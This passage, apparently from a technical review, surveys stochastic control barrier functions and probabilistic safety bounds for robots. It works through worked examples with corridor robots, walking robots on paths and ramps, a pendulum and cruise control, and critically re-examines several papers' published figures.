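Jang and Kim also simulate a vehicle that accelerates around a circular obstacle. It starts at rest, a tenth of the obstacle's radius from the edge, with noise acting on its acceleration. Their barrier function lets it approach at speeds up to the square root of the gap, which leaves room to brake. With their settings, the formula guarantees only about a 32 percent chance of staying safe for the first second. They acknowledge that the bound is far from the simulated results.

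### Searching for the best barrier function

Letting a computer choose B can also tighten a bound. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* divides the safe set into cells and gives each cell one value of B and one control. The average next value of B is then the sum of the cells' values, each weighted by the probability of landing in that cell. The method searches for the values and controls that give the lowest exit bound, which is the starting value of B plus its average rise over the horizon.

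The landing probabilities depend on where in its cell the system is, so the program assumes the worst case in each cell. The search would normally be hard because it multiplies unknown values of B by probabilities that depend on unknown controls, but the paper converts it into one linear program without further approximation. All of this computation happens before the machine moves. After that, the controller only looks up the control for its current cell.

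The program must handle every pair of cells. A thousand cells give a million pairs, and a grid of 100 by 100 cells gives 100 million. The method, like the equation for F, therefore suits systems with few state variables.

With enough cells, the method effectively finds the controller with the best bound of this form. The paper states that this is effectively the controller with the highest probability of safety, but the bound can be far from the true probability. The idle corridor robot shows this gap on its own because it has no controller to choose. For a start in the middle and a horizon of 10 seconds, x² is already the best possible B, yet it gives a bound of 10 percent on the exit probability, when the true value is 0.3 percent. More cells would bring the result closer to 10 percent, but never below it.

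### The slowest-decaying function

Jang, Mballo and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, take the barrier function from the motion of the system itself. Over long horizons, the probability of staying safe usually settles into a steady exponential decay:

F(x, T) ≈ constant × φ(x)·e^(−λT).

The decay rate λ is the same for every starting state, but the chance of staying safe for a long time varies with φ. If φ is half as large at one state as at another, a robot starting there is half as likely to stay safe for a long time. The function φ is the dominant eigenfunction of the operator that updates the safety probability, and its eigenvalue gives the decay rate.

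For the idle corridor robot with σ = 0.1, φ is cos(πx/2) and λ is 0.0123 per second. In the long run, a robot that starts halfway to a wall is 71 percent as likely to stay safe as one that starts in the middle. The drift of φ is exactly −λφ, so φ satisfies the zeroing condition with k = λ. Since the largest value of φ is 1, the zeroing bound then implies that the robot stays safe until time T with probability at least φ(x₀)·e^(−λT).

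| Start | Horizon | Exit bound from x² | Exit bound from φ | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 s | 10% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 m off the middle | 10 s | 35% | 37% | 11% |
| Middle | 60 s | 60% | 52% | 39% |
| Middle | 100 s | 100% | 71% | 63% |

The new bound is slightly worse over 10 seconds and clearly better over longer horizons, where it never reaches 100 percent. Its advantage is greatest when the robot steers. If the robot heads for the middle at 1 m/s per metre of offset, the φ bound over 10 seconds is below one in 10⁴¹, compared with 9.5 percent from x², because λ depends on how well the controller works.

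Power iteration can compute φ, starting from a function that is 1 at every safe state. Each update replaces the value at each state with the average value one step later, counting unsafe states as zero, and rescales the result. After many updates, only the slowest-decaying part remains, which is φ. Jang, Mballo and colleagues combine power iteration with improvements to a backup controller, so that φ describes a controller designed for safety, and they validate the method in simulation. An earlier paper, *Leakage Rate as a Measure of Continuous-Time Stochastic Set Invariance* by Jang, Yoon and Kim, studied how the chance of survival depends on the distribution of starting states.

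Storing φ on a grid takes as many values as storing F for a single horizon, so a grid is again infeasible for 12 state variables. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) learns φ instead and applies the learned filter to a simulated two-legged cheetah that should stay upright and a lunar lander that should land properly. The learned φ is only an approximation, so the zeroing bound holds for it only if it satisfies the zeroing condition at every safe state, which is hard to check in many dimensions.

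## A simulated walking robot on a narrow path: bounds from expected barrier values

The continuous-time guarantees assume a controller that reacts at every instant, but a robot's computer holds each command until its next update. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, therefore models robots in discrete time, where the state jumps from one update to the next and each jump includes one draw of the noise. The resulting guarantees apply only at the updates, so a robot that is on the path at every update may still leave it in between.

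### What can happen between updates

Without noise, a designer can close this gap with a margin. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive one from how quickly ḣ can change. Suppose the controller updates every Δt seconds and ḣ can fall by at most η per second. The machine then stays safe at all times if each command satisfies

ḣ ≥ −((1 − α)/Δt)·h + ½ηΔt

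at the moment of the update, where α is again the fraction of h that must remain after one step. The last term is the margin. With η = 4 m/s², 20 updates a second and α = 0.9, it stops h from falling once the machine is within 5 cm of the boundary. Updating ten times as often with the same α would shrink this strip to 0.5 mm. Breeden and colleagues tested their margins on a wheeled vehicle avoiding an obstacle and on a spacecraft changing its orientation. The new margins let both complete tasks that were impossible with an earlier, wider margin.

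*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a simpler margin, proportional to the update interval and the machine's top speed. For the wall robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, this margin would be 10 cm. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) covers systems that need a chain of barrier functions.

These margins assume a limit on how far the machine can move between updates, but Brownian noise has no such limit. If the wall robot with σ = 0.2 is 5 cm from the wall at two successive updates 0.05 seconds apart, the chance that it touched the wall in between is 8 percent. The chance is 67 percent at 2 cm and 0.005 percent at 10 cm. Over many updates, ignoring these contacts has about the same effect on the exit probability as moving the wall back by 0.58σ√Δt, or 2.6 cm here.

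Cosner notes that failures between updates are usually small because updates are frequent. Noise weakens this argument, because updating 100 times as often makes the 2.6 cm only ten times smaller.

### A condition on the average

In their 2023 paper, Cosner and colleagues require at every update that

average next value of h ≥ αh + b,

This is the condition behind Jang and Kim's variance bound. The constant offset b may also be negative, which lets h fall a little faster than α alone allows. With b = 0, the condition is the discrete version of the zeroing condition, with α = e^(−kΔt). At 20 updates a second, α = 0.99 corresponds to k = 0.2 per second and α = 0.9 to k = 2.1 per second.

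To derive an exit bound, suppose h never exceeds M, and consider M − h, as for the nonnegative-drift condition. The condition on the average implies that

average next value of M − h ≤ α(M − h) + φ, where φ = M(1 − α) − b.

Because of φ, M − h can rise on average, so it is not a supermartingale. Cosner and colleagues repair this by rescaling it and adding a reserve. At step j of K they define

W_j = (M − h_j)·θ^j + φ·(θ^(j+1) + … + θ^K),

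where θ is a free parameter between 1 and 1/α. In each step the first part rises by at most φθ^(j+1) on average, and the reserve falls by exactly that amount. W therefore never rises on average. It is also never negative, so Ville's inequality applies to it.

If the robot leaves the safe set at step j, W_j is at least Mθ^j plus the remaining reserve. In general this level depends on j, and the proof has to use the lowest one. When b is zero or positive, choosing θ = M/(αM + b) makes the level Mθ^K at every step. The starting value W₀ is then Mθ^K − h₀, and dividing it by the level gives

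exit probability over K steps ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·(α + b/M)^K.

In the simplest case b is zero, θ is 1/α, and the bound becomes

exit probability over K steps ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·α^K.

When b is negative, the best choice is again θ = 1/α, and the bound rises by (|b|/M)·(1 − α^K)/(1 − α).

### How quickly the guarantee empties

Suppose the wall robot starts 1.8 m from the wall, a dock keeps it from going farther than 2 m from the wall, and the controller updates 20 times a second. Then h₀/M = 1.8/2 = 0.9. The table assumes b = 0.

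| α | Fastest approach at 1.8 m | Exit bound, 20 steps (1 s) | Exit bound, 200 steps (10 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m/s | 10% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.04 m/s | 12% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 0.36 m/s | 26% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 m/s | 89% | 100% |

Lowering α from 0.99 to 0.9 lets the robot approach ten times as fast, but the bound for a single second rises from 26 to 89 percent. The effect of α also depends on the update rate. With α = 0.99, h must keep 82 percent of its value over a second at 20 updates a second, but only 0.004 percent at 1,000. A designer who speeds up the controller must therefore move α closer to 1 to keep the same guarantee.

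The true risk can be far lower. With σ = 0.1, a robot that approaches as fast as α = 0.9 allows has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching the wall in the first second. The bound is loose here because, like the zeroing bound, it must hold for any noise that satisfies the condition. For example, a machine could jump at every step either to the safest possible state, where h = M, or to a point just outside the safe set. If the average next value of h is exactly αh, the machine reaches M on the first step with probability αh₀/M and stays there on each later step with probability α. Its chance of staying safe for K steps is then (h₀/M)·α^K, which equals the bound, so a better bound needs more information about the noise.

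### The average of h and h at the average state

A safety filter has to predict the average of h at the next update. Predicting the average state and calculating h there is much easier, but gives a different result when h is curved. For example, in the corridor with h = 1 − x², suppose the robot's next position is equally likely to be 10 cm to the left or right of the middle. Its average position is the middle, where h = 1, but h is 0.99 at both possible positions, so the average of h is 0.99.

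Jensen's inequality states that for a function that curves downward, like this one, the average of h is never above h at the average state. A filter that uses the average state is therefore slightly too optimistic. Cosner and colleagues bound the error by

ψ = ½ × (largest curvature of h) × (total variance of the noise in one step),

and subtract a correction c in the filter:

h(average next state) − c ≥ αh.

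This guarantees the condition on the average with b = c − ψ, so choosing c = ψ gives b = 0. If h curves downward and the next state is linear in the control, the allowed controls form a convex set and the filter can find the best one quickly. The distance to a round obstacle curves upward, so it needs no correction, but the allowed controls no longer form a convex set.

Leaving out the correction raises the bound only slightly over a short horizon. With α = 0.99, h₀/M = 0.9 and ψ/M = 0.0022 (the value for the walking robot below), the bound over 20 steps rises from 26 to 30 percent.

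The noise also limits how strong a guarantee can be. When the robot is at the safest point, even the best control can only keep h(average next state) at M, so the filter needs M − c ≥ αM. Therefore α + b/M can be at most 1 − ψ/M. This is the discrete form of the problem in the middle of the corridor.

### A pendulum and a point in a square

In the pendulum test, a controller balances an inverted pendulum for one second, with an update every 10 milliseconds. At each update, noise typically shifts the angle by 0.3 degrees and the angular speed by 1.4 degrees per second. The safe set is an ellipse of angles and angular speeds. Cosner and colleagues state that the pendulum stays within 30 degrees of upright inside this set, but by their formula the angle can reach 37 degrees.

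They ran 500 simulations from each starting state, with c = ψ and the largest α that this correction permits. With the printed noise, ψ is 0.0037 and M is 1, so the exit bound for a pendulum that starts upright is 31 percent. The bound is this high partly because the formula for ψ applies the largest curvature in any direction to all the noise. The exact error is easy to calculate for a quadratic h, and here it is 0.0024. With this value in place of ψ, the same controller has a small positive b and its bound falls to 21 percent, although the pendulum moves just as before.

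The other small test uses a point of unit mass in a square with sides of length 1. Its main controller pushes it toward the right wall with a force of 50. The distance to the nearest wall, h, has a sharp ridge wherever the nearest wall changes, so the curvature formula does not apply. Cosner and colleagues replace h with a smooth function that is never larger than h and has a simple bound on its average under normally distributed noise. In 500 runs, the point left the square less often and by a smaller distance with their filter than with one that ignored the noise.

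This h depends only on position, so the filter does not brake in advance. If the point is moving at 1 unit per second, it needs a force of 40 in the opposite direction to be in the same place at the next update, 0.05 seconds later. That force reverses its velocity, and halfway through the interval the point is 0.0125 units past where it started. A point next to the wall can therefore cross it and return between two updates that both count as safe.

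### The walking robot

The main test simulates a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, on a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. The simulation calculates the motion of the whole body and legs 1,000 times a second. The safety filter uses a simpler model of only position and heading. Every 0.05 seconds it sets a walking velocity and a turning rate, which a lower-level controller converts into leg movements. Random disturbances to the body's position and speed imitate rough ground. The barrier function is h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line in metres.

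Cosner and colleagues treat all of the simple model's errors as noise. They recorded 15 minutes of simulated walking and measured the mean and variance of these errors. They then ran each of three controllers 50 times.

| Controller | What it takes into account | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller only | Direction of the path | Largest |
| Standard filter, α = 0.99 | Edges of the path | Between the other two |
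| Corrected filter, α = 0.99 | Edges, average error and variance | Smallest and fewest |

They give no counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but the printed settings help explain it. The average sideways error is 3.4 mm per update, or about 7 cm/s, which would carry an uncorrected robot from the middle of the path to its edge in about 7 seconds. The standard filter does not correct this drift while the robot is on the path, because the main controller commands no sideways motion. The filter's simple model therefore predicts that h will stay the same, and the constraint requires only that h keep at least 99 percent of its current value.

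The corrected filter starts to steer back when the robot is about 22 cm from the middle on the side it drifts toward. If it corrected only for variance, it would not start until 44 cm. Most of the extra caution in this test therefore comes from measuring the average error, which is unrelated to Jensen's inequality.

Even the corrected filter lets the robot drift outward. In the simple model, its average position settles about 44 cm from the middle, 6 cm from the edge, and noise moves it sideways by 1 to 2 cm at each update, so some violations are to be expected with these settings. One of the printed numbers must also be wrong, because the commanded speed of 0.2 m/s moves the robot forward 1 cm per update while the average forward error is −1.3 cm, which would make it walk backward.

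The proved guarantee for the whole path is very weak. At 0.2 m/s the walk takes 35 seconds, or 700 updates, and 0.99^700 is 0.0009. For a robot that starts in the middle, the proved lower bound on the chance of staying on the path is therefore 0.09 percent. A value of α closer to 1 would make the robot more cautious and raise the bound, but the noise limits how far. With ψ/M = 0.0022, no choice of α and c can raise the bound for 700 updates above 22 percent.

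### A bound that uses the size of the noise

In the thesis, Cosner calls the Ville bound "notably weak", partly because it uses so little information about the noise. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) keeps the condition on the average but replaces Ville's inequality with one that David Freedman published in 1975. Freedman's inequality also requires that, in one step, h never falls more than a fixed amount J below its predicted average and the variance of h is at most s². The first of these assumptions rules out normally distributed noise.

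With b = 0, let a = α^K·h₀/J and n = s²K/J². The bound is then

exit probability over K steps ≤ (n/(a + n))^(a+n)·e^a.

Here a is the starting margin after K steps of permitted decay, measured in units of the largest drop, and n is the total variance in the same units. If n is much larger than a, the bound is close to e^(−a²/(2n)). Doubling the starting margin then lowers a bound of 50 percent to about 6 percent.

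Freedman's proof also applies Ville's inequality, but to an exponential of the process, corrected for the accumulated variance. An exponential is never negative, so h no longer needs a largest value M. The bound therefore covers barrier functions such as the distance to an obstacle in open space, for which the older bound gives no guarantee. The exponential bound for the wall robot used the same idea.

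The table compares the two formulas for h₀ = 9, M = 10 and 20 steps. The largest drop is 1 and the variance is 1/3, as for noise spread evenly between −1 and +1. The last column uses a sharper estimate of the total variance that Cosner and colleagues also give. It accounts for the effect of early noise shrinking by a factor of α at each later step.

| α | Ville bound | Freedman bound | Freedman bound, sharper variance |
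|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 26% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 51% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 92% | 75% |

Cosner and colleagues prove that the Freedman bound is at least as good as the Ville bound when

α^K·h₀·J ≥ s²K and α^K·h₀ ≤ M − 2.6J.

In words, the total variance must be small compared with the remaining margin, and that margin must not be too close to M. Only the row for α = 0.99 meets both conditions, although the Freedman bound is also lower than the Ville bound for α = 1 and α = 0.95. The Ville bound is lower when the noise has a long time to accumulate and h need not fall on average. With α = 1 and 1,000 steps, the Ville bound stays at 10 percent while the Freedman bound reaches 89 percent.

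### Comparison with the worst case

Because the drop caused by noise is now bounded, a worst-case guarantee is also possible. If h starts inside the safe set, it can never fall below −J/(1 − α), which is −100 for J = 1 and α = 0.99. This guarantee always holds but is rarely useful, since it may still allow the robot to be deep inside the obstacle.

Cosner and colleagues compare the two approaches on a system in which h becomes 0.99h plus noise between −1 and +1 at each step. They test three noise distributions with 1,000 simulated runs and report that their bound stays above the observed exit rates. If the system starts on the boundary, h could fall to −63 after 100 steps in the worst case. The Freedman bound with the sharper variance gives at most a 3 percent chance that h falls below −30 within those 100 steps.

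After 400 steps this bound is 99 percent, although the true chance of falling below −30 is still practically zero. The formula multiplies the starting margin by α^K, which keeps shrinking, while the actual spread of h levels off. The uniform noise in this test has a variance of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.58, but the paper gives 1/3 as the largest standard deviation. Using that figure as the standard deviation would produce a bound that is too low.

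### A two-legged robot and an obstacle

The robot test in the 2024 paper simulates a simplified two-legged walker. The model treats the body as a mass at constant height on top of a leg, and updates its state once per footstep, three times a second. The controller decides where to put the next foot. The robot has to walk around a circular obstacle while random disturbances, each no larger than d_max, affect its position and speed.

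The barrier function is the distance to the edge of the obstacle. To keep the filter's problem convex, Cosner and colleagues replace the round obstacle at each step with a straight wall that touches it on the side facing the robot. The robot avoids the obstacle if it stays on the near side of the wall, but this constraint also rules out some safe footsteps. They ran 5,000 simulated walks and compared the exit rates with the bound for different values of d_max and α.

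The bound depends on the estimates of J and s². Cosner and colleagues use J = (5/3)·d_max and s² = ½·d_max², which are valid but larger than necessary. If the obstacle is large compared with the disturbance, the largest drop is close to d_max and the variance is close to ¼·d_max². For a robot that starts 1 m from the obstacle and walks for 20 seconds with α = 0.99 and d_max = 5 cm, the exit bound is 19 percent with the published estimates and 4 percent with the closer ones. As with the pendulum, a more careful calculation strengthens the guarantee without slowing the robot.

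The guarantee applies only at the moment of each footstep. At three updates a second, a robot walking at 0.6 m/s moves 20 cm between updates, so the gap between them matters much more here than for a filter that runs 20 times a second.

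## A walking robot on a slippery ramp: a probability limit at every step

The bounds for the robot on the narrow path rest on the average of h, and they weaken quickly when a smaller α lets the robot approach the edge faster. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, limit the risk of each step directly. At every update, their safety filter requires

probability that (next h ≥ αh) ≥ 1 − δ.

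This is a chance constraint, which requires an inequality to hold with at least a stated probability. The step risk is δ. Mestres and colleagues call h a probabilistic control barrier function if every safe state has an allowed control that satisfies the constraint.

The guarantee over several steps follows by multiplication. In a safe state h is at least zero, so if the next h is at least αh, the next state is safe too. The robot therefore survives the first step with probability at least 1 − δ. From whatever safe state it reaches, it survives the second step with at least the same probability, and so on:

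probability of K safe steps ≥ (1 − δ)^K.

To hold the total risk over K steps to ε, the designer sets δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K). For a total risk of 1 percent over 20 steps, δ is about 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 steps.

This bound does not depend on the retention factor α, so setting α = 0 keeps the same guarantee while requiring only that the next state be safe with probability 1 − δ. This can give the robot much more room to move. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a path 1 m wide, noise typically shifts it sideways by 3 cm per step, and the permitted risk is 10 percent over 20 steps. The expectation-based filter keeps its typical offset from the middle below 16 cm for those 20 steps, while a chance constraint with α = 0 lets it walk about 8 cm from the edge. A robot with momentum still needs an h that leaves room to brake.

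### Four ways to enforce the constraint

If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation and h is the distance to an edge, the filter can compute the probability exactly. Otherwise it needs a simpler condition that implies the chance constraint. The chance constraint requires the surplus G, defined as the next value of h minus αh, to be nonnegative with probability 1 − δ.

Markov's inequality needs the average of G and its largest possible value b. Outcomes with negative G cannot raise the average, so the average is at most b times the probability that G ≥ 0. The filter therefore requires

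average of G ≥ (1 − δ)b.

Cantelli's inequality needs the average of G and its standard deviation s. It gives

average of G ≥ s·√((1 − δ)/δ).

The other two conditions use recorded disturbances. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of G over N recordings is likely to lie from the true average, provided G always stays between known limits a and b. The filter applies Markov's condition to the recorded average and adds a margin of (b − a)·√(ln(2/β)/(2N)), where β is the permitted chance that the two averages differ by more than this margin.

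With sampled scenarios, the filter picks a control that keeps G ≥ 0 under every recorded disturbance. This needs no limits, averages or variances, but the set of controls that satisfy the constraint must be convex for each disturbance. Mestres and colleagues also test a fifth condition, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction, that allows the constraint to fail for a small fraction of the recorded disturbances.

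Conditions based on recordings involve both the risk from future noise and the probability that the recordings misrepresent that noise. Mestres and colleagues add up the second probability over the steps, so with a per-step value of β = 0.01 and 20 steps, the guarantee holds with 80 percent confidence.

### The price of ignorance

For an h that is linear in the noise, the table compares the margin Cantelli's inequality requires with the margin that is enough when the noise is known to be normal.

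| Step risk δ | Known normal noise | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 standard deviations | 3 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.05% (1% over 20 steps) | 3.3 | 45 |

With 3 cm of noise per step, the margins in the last row are 10 cm and, for Cantelli, 1.3 m. A robot can't stay 1.3 m from the edge of a path 1 m wide. But Cantelli's margin cannot be smaller if the designer knows only the average and the variance, because a robot that walks almost perfectly but slips by 45 standard deviations once in 2,000 steps has the same average and variance as one with ordinary noise.

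Recordings can replace this knowledge, but keeping the risk small requires many of them. For the same total risk of 1 percent over 20 steps, and a 1 percent chance of misleading data, sampled scenarios need about 15,000 recorded steps if only one control variable matters. That is 25 minutes of walking at ten updates a second. The Hoeffding and conformal conditions need at least 15 million steps, or more than two weeks of continuous walking, because their margins must be smaller than δ and shrink only as 1/√N.

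The form of h also matters. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* uses the distance to each edge instead of Mestres and colleagues' h = 0.25 − y², as on the narrow path. The noise then adds to the distance in the same way whatever the control is, so the computer can sort the recorded disturbances, discard as many of the worst as the step risk allows, and use the worst remaining one as the margin. The paper compares this method with the two distribution-free conditions in 500 runs of 20 steps, on a simulated robot whose main controller pushes it toward the edge at 1 m/s.

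| Method | Failures, 50% permitted | Failures, 10% permitted | Average computing time per step, 10% permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 5.8% | Not completed | 31 minutes |
| Scenarios | 0.4% | 0 | 390 ms |
| Sorted distances | 20.6% | 3.8% | 1.3 ms |

The scenario filter becomes more cautious as the data grow, because it must allow for the most extreme disturbance in the sample. The runs with a permitted risk of 10 percent used 108,430 samples. The largest of that many normally distributed disturbances is typically about 13 cm, but a margin of about 8 cm is enough. The sorted-distance filter still fails less than half as often as permitted, mainly because it reserves half of the risk allowed at each step for the far edge, which the robot never approaches.

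### Four hundred simulated walks

Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with ten updates a second and normally distributed sideways noise of standard deviation σ. The main controller walks straight ahead at 0.2 m/s. They ran each filter 400 times from the middle of the corridor, with δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. With these settings, the probability of staying in the corridor for 20 steps is guaranteed to be at least only 12 percent, since 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

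Every new filter failed far less often than the permitted 88 percent. Mestres and colleagues take this as a sign that their conditions may be conservative, but at moderate noise levels it is weak evidence, because a robot with no filter would also fail far less often than permitted. With σ = 6 cm, the level at which they plot the paths, such a robot would leave the corridor in only about 9 percent of runs. Its failure rate reaches 88 percent only when σ is about 19 cm.

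The noise level at which a filter no longer finds any permitted control is more informative.

| Filter | Smallest σ with no permitted control | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 3 cm | 3.5 ms |
| Hoeffding, 3,252 samples | 13 cm | 3.9 ms |
| Cantelli | 16 cm | 3.8 ms |
| Conformal, 300 samples | 20 cm | 5.7 ms |
| Scenarios, 113 samples | 21 cm | 80 ms |
| Expectation-based | 25 cm | 3.5 ms |

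If the filter knew that the noise was normal, it could cope with a σ of up to 30 cm.

The Markov figure cannot be right, because Hoeffding's condition is Markov's with an extra margin and so should fail first. In the middle of the corridor, the average next h is at most 0.25 − σ², so Markov's condition can be met up to σ = 16 cm and the expectation-based condition up to 50 cm. The likely cause is a mix-up between standard deviation and variance. The paper calls σ a standard deviation in the text but a variance in a caption, and replacing σ² with σ gives limits of 0.025 and 0.25, close to the printed values.

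Mestres and colleagues remark that the expectation-based filter tolerates more noise but misses the required safety level. Setting α = 0.01 is harmless in a chance constraint, but in the expectation-based bound it makes the proved probability of safety only 0.01^20, so that filter never had a useful guarantee.

### The ramp

The hardware test used a Unitree GO2, a four-legged robot, on a course 3 m long and 1 m wide. A wooden ramp covered in slippery plates sloped to one side and pushed the robot toward the edge. The main controller walked the robot forward at 1 m/s, and external cameras tracked its position. Mestres and colleagues first recorded the disturbances over 5,000 steps on the course, then compared three controllers.

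The robot consistently left the course under the main controller alone, and also with an ordinary filter that assumed no disturbance. The filter with Hoeffding's condition kept the robot on the course in four of five runs and made the remaining violations smaller. With only five runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 percent to more than 99 percent.

The proved figure is no stronger, because with β = 0.01, Hoeffding's margin for 5,000 samples rules out any δ below 2.3 percent, even if the ramp is perfectly still. At ten updates a second, the crossing takes 30 steps, so the best provable chance of success is about 50 percent.

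The test also does not show how much of the improvement came from correcting for the average push on the robot. A ramp that slopes sideways pushes the robot the same way at nearly every step, so a filter that corrected only for this average push might have done about as well. On the narrow path, the average error likewise accounted for most of the corrected filter's extra caution. The filter kept the full walking speed of 1 m/s as its target, but the paper does not report how long the crossings took.

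### When the same data shaped the earlier motion

The confidence of 1 − β holds for any one state chosen in advance, but the states the robot reaches depend on earlier controls, which the filter chose using the same recordings.

Suppose slipperiness varies over 100 spots on a ramp, and each spot has an independent 1 percent chance of looking safer in the data than it is. The filter restricts the robot least at the spots that look safest. If the main controller steers the robot to such a spot, the chance that the spot is misjudged can be as high as 63 percent, even though the confidence at any spot chosen in advance is 99 percent. Adding up β over the steps does not account for this risk, because the sum includes only the visited spots and not the effect of how the robot came to visit them.

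*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* acknowledges the same gap in its own pointwise result and therefore limits that result to a single step. For several steps, it fits one barrier function to the data for all states. If that function depends linearly on m adjustable coefficients, (2/δ)·(ln(1/β) + m) samples are enough to limit the step risk to δ in all states at once. With 20 coefficients, δ = 0.0005 and β = 0.01, that is about 98,000 samples.

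The gap is easier to close when the noise is the same everywhere, because the sorted-distance method then estimates its margins only once. If those margins are large enough, they are large enough at every position and step, so the confidence does not have to be divided among the steps.

A similar argument gives the scenario filter a stronger guarantee in the simulated corridor. That filter keeps the robot's predicted position far enough inside the corridor that none of the recorded disturbances would push it out. The robot can then leave only if a new disturbance falls outside the recorded range. With 113 samples, the chance that this range covers less than 90 percent of all disturbances is about 1 in 11,000, wherever the robot is. The confidence for the whole run is therefore above 99.99 percent, well above the stated 80 percent. The argument does not apply to the real ramp, because the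 slip there depends on which plate the robot steps on.

The Hoeffding and conformal proofs have a related weakness within a single step. Their inequalities hold for a control fixed in advance, but the filter uses the data to choose its control. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) avoids this by requiring that h split into one part that depends on the controlled car and another that depends on the car ahead, so the choice of control cannot affect the noise statistics.

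The usual conformal margin is correct on average over many datasets, but a car keeps using one dataset, and about half of the possible datasets give too small a margin. In their simulations, only 52 percent of 10,000 trials with the usual margin met the target of 80 percent safety over 10 steps. With a correction for a fixed dataset, 99.97 percent did, far above the required 85 percent. The correction lowers the acceleration limit by 0.54 m/s², but exact counting with the binomial distribution, as in the sorted-distance method, would reduce that loss to about 0.08 m/s².

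### Which dimension sets the number of scenarios

Mestres and colleagues print a scenario count that grows with the number of noise variables. But the theorem behind it, from Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, uses the number of decision variables, which here are the controls. The number of scenarios needed depends on how many recorded disturbances would each change the filter's choice if removed. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) explains that convexity keeps the number of such disturbances at or below the number of decision variables.

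For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the exact formula requires 44 samples with one variable and 81 with three. If a designer with one noise variable and three controls recorded only 44 disturbances, the chance of misleading data could be 17 percent instead of 1 percent.

The simulated robot has one noise variable and three controls (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), but the mistake does no harm there. The 113 samples come from a simplified formula that overestimates how many are needed, and they are enough for three controls. The corridor also limits only the sideways motion. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2012) shows that a constraint needs fewer samples when it leaves some directions free, so the count for one variable is correct here.

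### When the assumed noise is wrong

Assuming normal noise allows the small margin of 3.3 standard deviations, but the guarantee is sensitive to that assumption. If the noise is 20 percent stronger than assumed, the total risk over 20 steps rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. If the noise has the assumed variance but follows a Laplace distribution, in which large disturbances are more common, the risk is about 9 percent.

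Methods based on recorded noise adapt to the shape of its distribution. The sorted-distance filter stayed within its permitted risk of 10 percent in simulations with two heavy-tailed distributions, one of them Laplace. But the guarantee holds only for noise similar to what was recorded. If the plates were dry during the recording and wet during the test, the guarantee would no longer hold, however many samples had been recorded.

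Dependence over time is a problem here too, as with the highway filters. The cruise-control simulation draws a new, independent acceleration for the leading car every hundredth of a second, so the car's speed typically changes by only 7 cm/s in a second. The method allows the following car 5.9 m/s² more acceleration than a worst-case design that assumes the leader may brake at 8 m/s², but real drivers sometimes brake that hard. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover dependence over time or a change in the distribution.

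### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. Suppose that under either of two controls, 95 of 100 equally likely outcomes leave the robot 10 cm inside the edge of the ramp. The other five leave it 1 cm past the edge under the first control and 2 m past under the second. A chance constraint with δ = 5 percent allows both.

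Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of worst outcomes. Over the worst 10 percent, the first control leaves the robot 4.5 cm inside the edge on average and the second leaves it 95 cm outside. A filter that requires this average to be nonnegative accepts the first control and rejects the second. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, build such a filter by requiring

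CVaR of the next h ≥ αh.

They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must not cross a line. Their h includes the cart's speed, so the filter leaves room to brake. A filter based on the plain average often let the cart cross the line. One based on the average over the worst 1 percent kept the cart on the safe side throughout the run they show. Each control took about 0.7 ms to compute.

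If the CVaR over the worst fraction δ of outcomes is at least αh, at most a fraction δ of outcomes can fall below αh, so the chance constraint and the bound (1 − δ)^K also hold. The converse is false. At the 5 percent level, the first control above satisfies the chance constraint, but its CVaR is −1 cm, so the filter would reject it.

*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* describes CVaR methods as prone to conservatism. For normal noise, the extra caution is modest. Replacing a probability limit with CVaR raises the margin from 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations at a step risk of 10 percent, and from 3.3 to 3.6 at 0.05 percent.

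Over several steps, CVaR becomes much stricter than its level suggests, because Singletary and colleagues apply it to its own result at each step. If the noise simply adds up, the 5 percent level after two steps refers to the one run in 400 in which both disturbances were among the worst 5 percent. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) argues that the standard definition of CVaR does not extend naturally to problems with several steps.

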